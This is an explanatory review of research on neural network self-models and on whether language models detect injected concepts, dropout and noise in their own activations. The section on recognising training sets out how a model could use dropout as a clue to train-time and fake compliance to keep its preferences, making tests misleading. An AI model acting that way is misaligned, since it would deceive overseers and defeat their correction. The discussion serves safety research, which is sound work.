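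The agent could not see its window directly or remember where it had moved it. In a transformer, by contrast, attention heads write their results to the residual stream, where later layers can read them. A separate record of where a head had attended would help only if later computation depended on the source of some information and that source could not be inferred from the information itself.

### Predicting attention and being easier to predict

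A self-model might also help a network deal with other networks. *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks* (Farrell, Ziman and Graziano, 2024) tested this with image classifiers that use transformer attention. Some had an added module that predicted the network's own attention and adjusted it by switching off some attention scores. Classification counted for 95% of their training objective and self-prediction for 5%.

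The researchers recorded the attention scores of one network, the sender, while it classified images, and shuffled the scores in half of the recordings. They then froze most of a second network, the receiver, and trained the rest of it to distinguish real recordings from shuffled ones. The table gives the receiver's accuracy in per cent, where guessing would give 50.

| | Receiver with a self-model | Receiver without |
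|---|---|---|
| Sender with a self-model | 80.9 | 70.6 |
| Sender without | 54.6 | 52.8 |

Networks with a self-model were better at judging the attention of others, but the larger effect was that their own attention became easier to judge. Adding the self-model did not improve image classification or transfer between image tasks, so a general improvement in performance is unlikely to explain these effects.

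However, the larger effect may not come from self-prediction. The recordings from senders with a self-model included the adjustments, which set some scores to zero, while the recordings from the other senders contained the original scores. Shuffling may be easier to detect in a pattern with many zeros. A sender that adjusted its attention without having to predict it would be a better control.

Farrell and colleagues also had pairs of networks colour in a picture together. On each turn, both networks chose pixels without seeing the other's choice, and their shared reward was

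R = 0.5 × new pixels / (1 + 1.7 × overlapping pixels)

A hundred new pixels earn 50 points if none overlap, but only 2.8 if ten do. The average score was 2.04 for pairs in which both networks had a self-model, 1.91 for mixed pairs, and 1.76 for pairs without self-models. In mixed pairs, the network with the self-model coloured few pixels while its partner coloured more and more. Farrell and colleagues take this as a sign that the network with the self-model had become predictable to its partner, but a network that colours very few pixels is also easy to avoid, whether or not it is predictable.

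An earlier study suggests why self-prediction could make a network easier to read. Premakumar, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems*, trained classifiers to predict some of their own activations by minimising

L = w_c L_c + (w_s / n) ‖â − a‖²

where L_c is the classification loss, a contains the n activations to predict, â is the network's prediction, and w_c and w_s set the importance of the two tasks. Because a depends on the network's weights as much as â does, the network can reduce the error by predicting better or by making its activations more predictable. If every activation were constant, prediction would be trivial, though the network could no longer classify anything.

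The networks did become simpler. The weights in their final layers clustered more closely around zero, and an estimate of the number of effective parameters fell as self-prediction counted for more. On handwritten digits, accuracy did not improve, and the smallest networks failed to learn the main task when self-prediction counted for too much. In these digit networks, the layer that predicted the activations also received them as direct input, so it could in principle have copied them. A network can therefore do well at predicting itself without learning much about how it works.

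### Attention schemas in larger transformers

*Attention Schema-based Attention Control (ASAC)* (Saxena, Jurado Ruiz and colleagues, 2025) builds a simplified model of attention, or schema, into the attention calculation. A module takes the scores that a transformer computes from its queries and keys and compresses them into entries from a limited set of learned codes, which are meant to act as the schema. It then reconstructs the scores from the codes and adds the result to the original scores.

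Vision transformers with the module learned faster and were usually more accurate. When one network had to answer two different questions about pictures of triangles, the module raised accuracy from 78.7% to 96.7%. Its effects on resistance to deliberately altered images were mixed. The network used significantly different codes for photographs of objects and of house numbers, but similar codes for images of eight eye diseases, which suggests the codes reflect the type of image.

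To test the module on language, Saxena and colleagues added it to the last layer of DistilBERT, a small pre-trained model. Most gains were below one percentage point, and some were not statistically significant. The largest was on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, where accuracy rose from 58.7% to 62.4%. But the comparison model started with random weights in its last layer, while the model with the module kept its pre-trained ones, so the gains may not be due to the module. Compressing attention scores also doesn't give the rest of the network a description of its attention that it could use for other purposes.

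In *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (Tomaszewski, 2026), a system disables or replaces its own components, observes how its performance changes, and trains a predictor on the results. The predictor's average error on interventions the system had not tried fell from 0.0335 after 4 experiments on pairs of components to 0.0148 after 56. When Tomaszewski scrambled which result belonged to which intervention, the error was about five times as large, so the predictor had learned something specific about the system.

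Using the self-model's predictions to choose structural changes reduced the shortfall from the best available choice by 31.7% compared with choosing at random. The self-model was accurate, but in this system using it was not significantly better than remembering the results of past experiments, which takes less compute.

All these networks had a module or an objective that encouraged a self-model. Normandale, Afsharnia and colleagues (2026), in *Frontiers of Self-Attention and Artificial Consciousness*, argue that the largest language models have developed attention schemas without one, citing signs that they can monitor and redirect their attention. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) gives a reason to be cautious about such signs. It studied models that return to the original subject after researchers steer their activations towards an irrelevant one,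 and found that when they correct themselves depends largely on the text already written. Recent text did not fully explain why the models then stayed on the subject, but something other than a model of attention could be the cause. Normandale and colleagues propose a suitable test: find a candidate self-model inside the network, disturb it, and check whether both the network's priorities and its reports about them change as predicted.

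### Forward self-models

A forward self-model is a small network that predicts a larger network's activations at a later layer from those at an earlier one. If x₇ and x₈ are the activations at layers 7 and 8, the small network g learns to minimise

‖g(x₇) − x₈‖²

on average, while the larger network, the host, stays frozen. *Forward Self-Model Checkpoints* describes a version for Llama 3.2 1B. The predictor has 26.2 million parameters, 2.1% of the host's total, and trained on activations from 100 million tokens of text. Its predictions have a cosine similarity of 0.937 to the real activations.

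Both figures need context. One layer of Llama 3.2 1B has about 61 million parameters, so the predictor is more than two fifths the size of the layer whose work it approximates. The cosine similarity is also less impressive than it looks, because each layer only adds to the residual stream. Suppose a layer's addition is a third as long as the existing state and at right angles to it. Copying the old state unchanged would then give a similarity of

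1 / √(1 + (1/3)²) ≈ 0.95

without predicting anything.

A substitution test is more informative. It replaces the host's real activations with the predicted ones, lets the host continue from them, and measures the KL divergence between the resulting next-token probabilities and the originals. The predictor achieved 74% recovery on this measure. If recovery has its usual meaning, the predictor avoided about three quarters of the divergence that a crude replacement would cause. For a toy model with 28.9 million parameters, a 330,000-parameter predictor reached a cosine similarity of 0.972 and 94% recovery.

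Despite the name, these results are not evidence that Llama represents its own layers. Layer 8 computes its output from layer 7's activations by a fixed rule, and a flexible enough predictor network can learn to approximate that rule from examples. In principle, this would also work on a transformer with random weights, which has learned nothing. The learned approximation is stored in the predictor's weights. Llama was frozen throughout and never received the predictions, so it could not have used them.

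*Measuring In-Context Computation Complexity via Hidden State Prediction* (2025) measured how well models can predict their own future hidden states as they move through a text. The prediction error was high when a model was working out a new formal language from examples or processing complex code, and low when it was retrieving memorised sequences or reading random data. A self-model would therefore be most useful during complex computation, which is also when it would be hardest to learn.

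To show that a network represents its own layers, researchers would need to find, within its activations, a prediction of what a later layer will compute that is distinct from the ordinary state that layer takes as input. Changing only the prediction should then change the network's behaviour. Ordinary training may do little to produce such a prediction in a transformer, because the later layer will do the computation anyway and its result will be available as soon as it is needed.

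## Whether models can tell that their own computation was disturbed

A network that represents its own processing might detect interference with that processing. Researchers can test this in ordinary language models by altering the activations without changing the text, then asking the model what happened. The experiments with concepts inserted into the KV cache were developed from a simpler test, in which the disturbance is still present when the model answers.

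### Injected thoughts

Lindsey told Claude models that researchers could inject "thoughts" into their activations and might do so on any given trial. On each trial, Lindsey asked the model whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what it was about. On some trials, Lindsey added the vector for one of 50 random words to the residual stream from just before the question through the reply. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before it mentioned the word, since otherwise it could have inferred the injection from its own reply.

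Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and the best layer, about two thirds of the way through the network. None of the production models reported an injection in 100 trials without one. Opus 4.1 did best with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal". It detected random vectors only when they were larger, and even then it reported only 9 out of 100.

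The question also mattered. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", without explaining the experiment, injections raised the share of positive answers from 20% to 42%. But the model seemed to have recognised the injection in only two of the 50 replies.

Noticing an injection is harder to explain than naming the concept. A vector for "bread" makes a model more likely to write "bread" whatever the question, but to notice the injection, the model must somehow compare its current state with the state that would fit the context. Lindsey suggests that models may have a mechanism for detecting anomalies. Training did not include injections, so any such mechanism must have developed for another purpose.

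*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) argues that models often detect that something is wrong but cannot identify the concept, and then guess common words such as "apple".

### Dropout and noise in one sentence

To avoid pushing the model towards particular words, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026), in *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, used random disturbances that have no meaning. The researchers, who work at the organisation LawZero, compared two kinds. If x is one number in an activation vector, then

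dropout: x becomes 0 with probability p, and x / (1 − p) otherwise

Gaussian noise: x becomes x + ε

where ε is a random number from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Neither changes the average value of x, but they scatter it differently. With p = 0.5, dropout turns 4 into 0 or 8, and 0.1 into 0 or 0.2. Noise with σ = 1 typically shifts both numbers by about 1. A simple probe should easily distinguish the two, as the researchers point out, but that would not show that the model can.

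Researchers tested eight open models with 8 to 36 billion parameters. While a model read one sentence, they disturbed the outputs of its attention and MLP components in every layer. The model then had to choose between two answers without first writing any reasoning.

In the easiest test, the prompt contained two copies of a sentence. The researchers disturbed the model's computation on one copy, and the model had to say which. Every model reached at least about 80% accuracy once the disturbance was strong enough, and most reached 100%. Most models still reached 90% when the sentence was only three tokens long. Disturbing only the first third of the layers worked slightly better than disturbing all of them.

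A disturbance might draw a model towards the affected sentence, whatever the question. To check this, Fornasiere and colleagues showed the models two sentences on different topics, disturbed one, and asked which sentence was about a given topic, such as animals. The correct sentence was the disturbed one in about half of the trials, so a model that always chose the disturbed sentence would have scored about 50%. Each model stayed above 95% over a range of disturbance strengths at which it could also locate the disturbance. The researchers used only these ranges in later tests.

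When the disturbance was in the second copy of the sentence, most models gave that copy a higher probability than they did without the disturbance. This is evidence against another possible explanation, that models identify the disturbed copy by picking the one that seems less likely. The researchers speculate that models instead track how much activations differ from what is normal at that layer and token, but they did not test this.

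In the next test, the researchers gave each model a single sentence and asked whether they had disturbed it. Without a disturbance, no model answered "yes" more than 12.6% of the time. At the top of the range, most models answered "yes" at least 66% of the time for dropout and 95.9% for noise. Llama 3.1 8B, Olmo 3.1 32B and Gemma 4 31B did less well.

The same disturbances did not make the models say "yes" to everything. No model said "yes" more than 17.1% of the time to questions whose correct answer was "no", such as whether an English sentence was in French. Questions the models could not answer, such as whether a coin had landed on heads, are a better check for bias. The answers to these mostly reflected whether each model usually preferred "yes" or "no".

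### Naming the disturbance

In the hardest test, models had to say whether the disturbance was dropout or noise. Most were above chance overall, but stronger disturbances often made them less accurate. Only Qwen3-32B and Qwen3.8-27B became more accurate with stronger disturbances of both kinds.

Even this improvement was small. Qwen3-32B nearly always answered "dropout". From the weakest to the strongest disturbance, its accuracy rose from 95.8% to 99.0% on dropout and from 4.4% to 14.5% on noise, or from about 50% to 57% on average. The pattern was clearer when the researchers replaced the labels with "masking" and "jitter", between which the model had almost no initial preference. It then identified noise correctly 86.7% of the time.

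One kind of disturbance might favour a particular word by chance, so the researchers tried about 50 unrelated pairs of labels, including "X" and "Y", "vanilla" and "chocolate", and "rotation" and "permutation". None produced the same pattern, so coincidence is an unlikely explanation for the two Qwen models' results. This does not explain how a model could connect the word "dropout" with an effect on its own activations. According to the models' technical reports, none of the eight was trained with either disturbance.

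Most of the models could learn to tell dropout from noise from examples. The researchers disturbed a series of sentences and labelled each one correctly, then asked about a new sentence. With up to nine pairs of examples, three models exceeded 75% accuracy on average, while Llama 3.1 8B stayed near chance. When the researchers swapped the labels, calling dropout "noise" and noise "dropout", the two Qwen models still learned but did worse. Swapping the labels "X" and "Y" made little difference, which suggests that the words "dropout" and "noise" were not arbitrary labels to the Qwen models.

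### When the ability appears

Olmo's developers publish versions of the model from each stage of training, so Fornasiere and colleagues could see when it learned to locate a disturbance. Accuracy stayed near chance for most of the first stage of pretraining and rose towards the end, long after the model could answer questions about what the sentences said. The finished base model was above chance before any post-training, and later versions exceeded 95%.

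The ability to report an injected concept seems to develop later. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces it to direct preference optimisation (DPO), a post-training stage that uses pairs of replies to teach the model to favour the better one. Before DPO, Olmo claimed to detect an injection about as often when there was none as when there was one. Fine-tuning on only the better replies did not remove these false alarms, so the comparison between replies seems to matter.

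Fornasiere and colleagues' results help reconcile these findings. In their yes-or-no test, Olmo already said "yes" more often when disturbances were stronger, even before DPO. After DPO, it said "yes" less often, both about disturbances and about unanswerable questions such as the coin toss, but remained equally sensitive. DPO may therefore affect how much evidence a model needs before it reports something unusual, a threshold that doesn't apply when the model chooses between two sentences.

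### Recognising that training is under way

Dropout matters because it can be part of a model's infrastructure. Some developers apply it during training, to stop the network from relying too heavily on a few connections, and turn it off when they deploy the model. A model that recognised dropout would have a clue to whether it was being trained or deployed, even if the text was identical in both cases.

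The model would also have a reason to use the clue. Suppose it prefers one answer during training but expects another to be rewarded. If it gives the answer it prefers, the update may change its preferences. It can keep those preferences, and act on them after deployment, by giving the answer it expects to be rewarded whenever it detects dropout. Tests of its behaviour during training would then be misleading. More realistic test prompts would not help, because the clue is not in the prompt.

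The experiments did not demonstrate this possible risk. Many recent models train without dropout, though Fornasiere and colleagues cite a 2026 model from Microsoft that uses it. The prompts in the naming test also mentioned dropout, and the test disturbed only one sentence, so the model could compare it with undisturbed activations from the rest of the prompt. During training, dropout would normally affect the whole text. The researchers propose testing models that trained with dropout, which might recognise it more easily.

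### A general shift towards "yes"

The yes-or-no question has attracted the most criticism. Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, injected concept vectors into Llama 3.1 8B while it read a sentence, then asked whether it had detected an injected thought there. They measured how far the injection moved the model towards "yes":

shift = [ℓ(yes) − ℓ(no)] with injection − [ℓ(yes) − ℓ(no)] without

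where ℓ is the logit of each answer. With a strong injection in the first layer, the average shift was +3.19, which looked like detection with 97.3% accuracy. But the same injections produced a shift of +3.22 when the researchers asked unrelated questions whose answer was obviously "no". Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts had a correlation of 0.999. The apparent accuracy also depended on correcting for the model's initial preference for "no", which was 3.96. A shift of 3.19 is not enough to overcome that preference, so on average the model still favoured "no".

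*Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026), by three of the same researchers, found the same problem in other small models. The evidence from larger models is different. Lindsey injected the same vectors before unrelated questions and found no increase in positive answers from Claude. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* tested whether Gemma 3 27B only responds to a single direction that favours "yes". The test used the difference between two concept vectors, v, and its opposite, −v. If only one such direction mattered, v and −v could not both trigger a report, because one of them would push towards "no". But for pairs of concepts that the model usually detected, both triggered one 23.3% of the time.

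Hahami and colleagues also devised tests in which a shift towards "yes" would not help. They showed Llama ten sentences, injected a concept into one, and asked which it was. The model chose correctly up to 88% of the time, against 10% by chance. When they injected a concept into two sentences at different strengths, it picked the stronger injection up to 83% of the time, against 50% by chance.

Both abilities depended on injecting the concept in roughly the first six of Llama's 32 layers. Accuracy fell to chance when the injection came much later, which left fewer layers to turn the disturbance into an answer. After an injection in the third layer, all 32 attention heads in the next layer shifted their attention most strongly towards the affected sentence. Answers decoded from the activations of intermediate layers improved gradually. In a version with five sentences, their accuracy rose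 from 28% after layer 4 to 72% by layer 20.

The best layers in Opus 4.1 and Gemma 3 27B were much deeper, so this limit may apply only to some models or tasks.

### Disturbances and strange text

A model that detects a disturbance in its activations might be responding to anything unusual, including unusual text. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, tested this by adding a third condition to Lindsey's experiment. They left the activations alone and told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept and wanted to relate everything to it.

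When asked to choose between an injected thought and no intervention, Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma 3 27B detected many real injections and made few false reports on normal prompts. But they also reported injected thoughts when the text was strange but nothing had been injected. When they could also answer that someone had manipulated the text, Llama performed near chance and chose "injected thought" too often, while Gemma mostly answered that nothing had happened. Qwen 2.5 72B rarely reported either kind of intervention.

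These models therefore could not reliably tell where an anomaly came from. But the result does not show that they ignored their internal states, because the strange instruction also changes the activations, perhaps much as an injected vector does. In the tests by Fornasiere et al. and Hahami et al., all the sentences came from the same ordinary sources, so the models could not use strange text to identify the sentence the researchers had disturbed.

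Singh and colleagues found a more serious problem when they asked models to predict labels derived from the models' own activations. They labelled each sentence as belonging to one of two groups, according to its activations along some direction. After being given labelled examples, models could often label new sentences correctly, but simple classifiers given only the words' initial embeddings did about as well. When they chose a direction by training a probe on random labels, so that it no longer matched the sentences' meaning, the models' accuracy fell close to that of always choosing the more common label.

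They also argue that no behavioural test can establish introspection in the strong sense, because every answer a model gives depends on its activations. A model that labels a film review as positive uses its own representation of sentiment, but nobody calls that introspection. On their view, introspection requires a separate process that is about the model's other computation.

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) disagree in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*. They count the detection of an anomaly as introspection if the report depends on the internal change, does not rely on text the model has already written, and is not a direct translation of the change into words. The disagreement is partly about how to define introspection. Under either definition, locating a disturbance is evidence for the narrower claim that a model can report something about its computation that is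 not in the text.

### What the activations contain and what the model reports

A failure to report a disturbance could mean that it left no usable trace, or that the model didn't turn the trace into an answer. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, tried to separate these explanations in eight open models. Ferrara altered their activations while they worked on questions from standard benchmarks, then asked whether anything had changed. Three controls set the standard that a report had to beat:

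- trials with no alteration, which catch models that always answer "yes"
- random alterations, ideally adjusted to affect the output as much as the main one does
- an unaltered copy of the model that sees only the text, to measure what any reader could infer

No model's reports distinguished altered trials from unaltered ones. The most precise estimate, from 11,216 pairs of trials, was 0.5007, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. There was therefore little to rule out with the text-only observer. The observer will matter more if a future model beats chance, and Ferrara used only the weakest of its three planned versions.

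The activations contained information about the alteration. Linear probes at the altered layer detected it with 95.8% accuracy in Qwen2.5-7B and 75.0% in Mistral 7B. In later layers, probes made no errors on 48 test examples. A version of Qwen that Ferrara fine-tuned to report alterations was right on all 200 test trials. Without this training, Qwen always answered "no", but its confidence in that answer was lower after an alteration. Its confidence distinguished altered from unaltered trials with a score of 0.647.

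The null result is less general than the number of models suggests, because the precise estimate comes only from Qwen and Mistral. The comparison of all eight models produced only 508 usable pairs. Ferrara's main tests altered the 16th layer, and a broader set covered layers 8 to 31. Ferrara did not test the first six layers, where Hahami and colleagues' model mainly located injections.

In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) compared a model's answers with the predictions of linear probes over the course of training. They showed Olmo 3 32B nine sentences, added a vector four times as long as a typical activation to one of them in the first layer, and asked the model which one they had altered. On the same trials, a linear probe predicted which sentence had been altered from the activations at the position where the model would answer.

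| Stage of training | Probe (%) | Model's answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 98.3 | 11.1 |
| Finished base model | 99.1 | 89.6 |

Guessing would give 11.1%, so the location was easy to decode long before the model could report it. Even before training, the probe reached 37.2%, compared with 11.3% for a probe trained on shuffled labels. In separate tests on networks with random weights, Rubin and colleagues could detect the location above chance after 256 further tokens of text. Attention carries some trace of a large disturbance forward even in an untrained network.

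Training thus seems to teach the model to use a trace that the architecture already provides. Success at locating a disturbance is therefore weaker evidence of general self-knowledge, since other facts about the computation may leave no such simple trace. The answers also depended heavily on the setting. When the vector was added six layers later, the finished base model was right only 37.7% of the time.

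### Heads that affect whether and where

Zou and colleagues looked for the model components that turn an injection into a report. Their prompts contained ten labelled tokens, and they injected a concept at one token or at none. The model had to give the label of the affected token or answer "none", and they recorded its most likely answer before it wrote anything. They tested three small models, using concepts the models located relatively well.

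The researchers found two groups of attention heads with different effects. The gate heads, in the middle layers, affect whether the model reports any position. When they replaced the outputs of 32 of these heads with outputs from a run without an injection, the model answered "none" more often. Copying outputs from a run with an injection into a run without one made the model falsely report a position more often.

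Each model had only one or two router heads, which are in a later layer and help select the position the model reports. After an injection, these heads attended more to the token just after the affected one, where information about the change had apparently collected. When the researchers redirected this attention to another position, the model most often reported that position instead.

To separate the two roles, they took gate outputs and router outputs from runs with injections at different positions and copied both into a clean run. The last two columns of the table show which position the model then reported. All figures are percentages, averaged over six sets of labels.

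| Model | Correct position after an injection | "None" without an injection | Crossed test: gate position | Crossed test: router position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54.5 | 89.4 | 2.9 | 38.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.3 | 62.8 | 3.2 | 37.8 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66.0 | 87.8 | 4.9 | 40.1 |

The reported position mostly followed the router heads. But when the gate heads had clean outputs, giving the router heads their outputs from an injected run did not fully restore reports. A model can therefore carry information about where a disturbance occurred and still say that none occurred.

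An injection changes the key vectors that the gate heads compare with their query. Some concepts were easier to locate than others, mainly because the changes they caused overlapped more with that query. The main component of the change was only 1.08 to 1.22 times as large for the easy concepts, but its overlap with the query was 1.20 to 1.80 times as large. A large disturbance can therefore go undetected if its direction has little overlap with the query.

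This may explain why the models in this experiment located random vectors of the same size less often than they would have by guessing. By contrast, Rubin and colleagues used random vectors in half of their trials, and Olmo averaged 89.6%, so it must have located at least 79% of the random vectors even if it located every concept vector. But those vectors were very large and affected a whole sentence, and Olmo could not answer "none".

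*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* describes a similar division in Gemma 3 27B. Some features respond to injections in many directions and suppress later features that make the model answer "no" by default. Post-training appears to strengthen this default. When the researchers removed a direction associated with refusing requests, the detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and the rate of false reports rose from 0% to 7.3%.

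### Which contents a model can put into words

Even when a model detects a disturbance, it may have no words for it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026, examines which parts of a model's activations it can report. The study calculates how a small change at one layer affects the final state at the same and later positions, averaged over a thousand texts:

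J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

If W is the matrix that turns final states into logits, each row of WJ is the direction for one token in the vocabulary. Moving the activation along the direction for "lightning" makes the model more likely to say "lightning", though not necessarily straight away. The study calls combinations of a few such directions the J-space.

The researchers split concept vectors into a part inside the J-space, which typically accounted for only 6–7% of a vector's variance, and a remainder. They then asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and replaced its internal representation of that item with that of another. Using the J-space part for the replacement put the new item in the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they used the remainder, scaled to the same size.

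Injected thoughts gave a similar result. The model often named a concept when the researchers injected the part inside the J-space, but rarely when they injected the remainder, even at several times the strength. When they stopped the remainder from re-entering the J-space in later layers, its small effect almost disappeared.

The method chooses directions by their effect on words, so we would expect them to influence verbal reports. It is more informative that the rest of a concept vector has so little influence on those reports. The test is also more about naming a concept than noticing a disturbance, and the method covers only concepts that correspond to single tokens.

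The distinction may help explain why models could locate dropout and noise much more easily than they could name them. A model only needs to connect a disturbance with a sentence's label to locate it, but naming it requires connecting an unfamiliar pattern in the model's activations with a word it learned from text. The same obstacle could arise with an expert's routing score or a cached key, which a model can use without having learned to describe.
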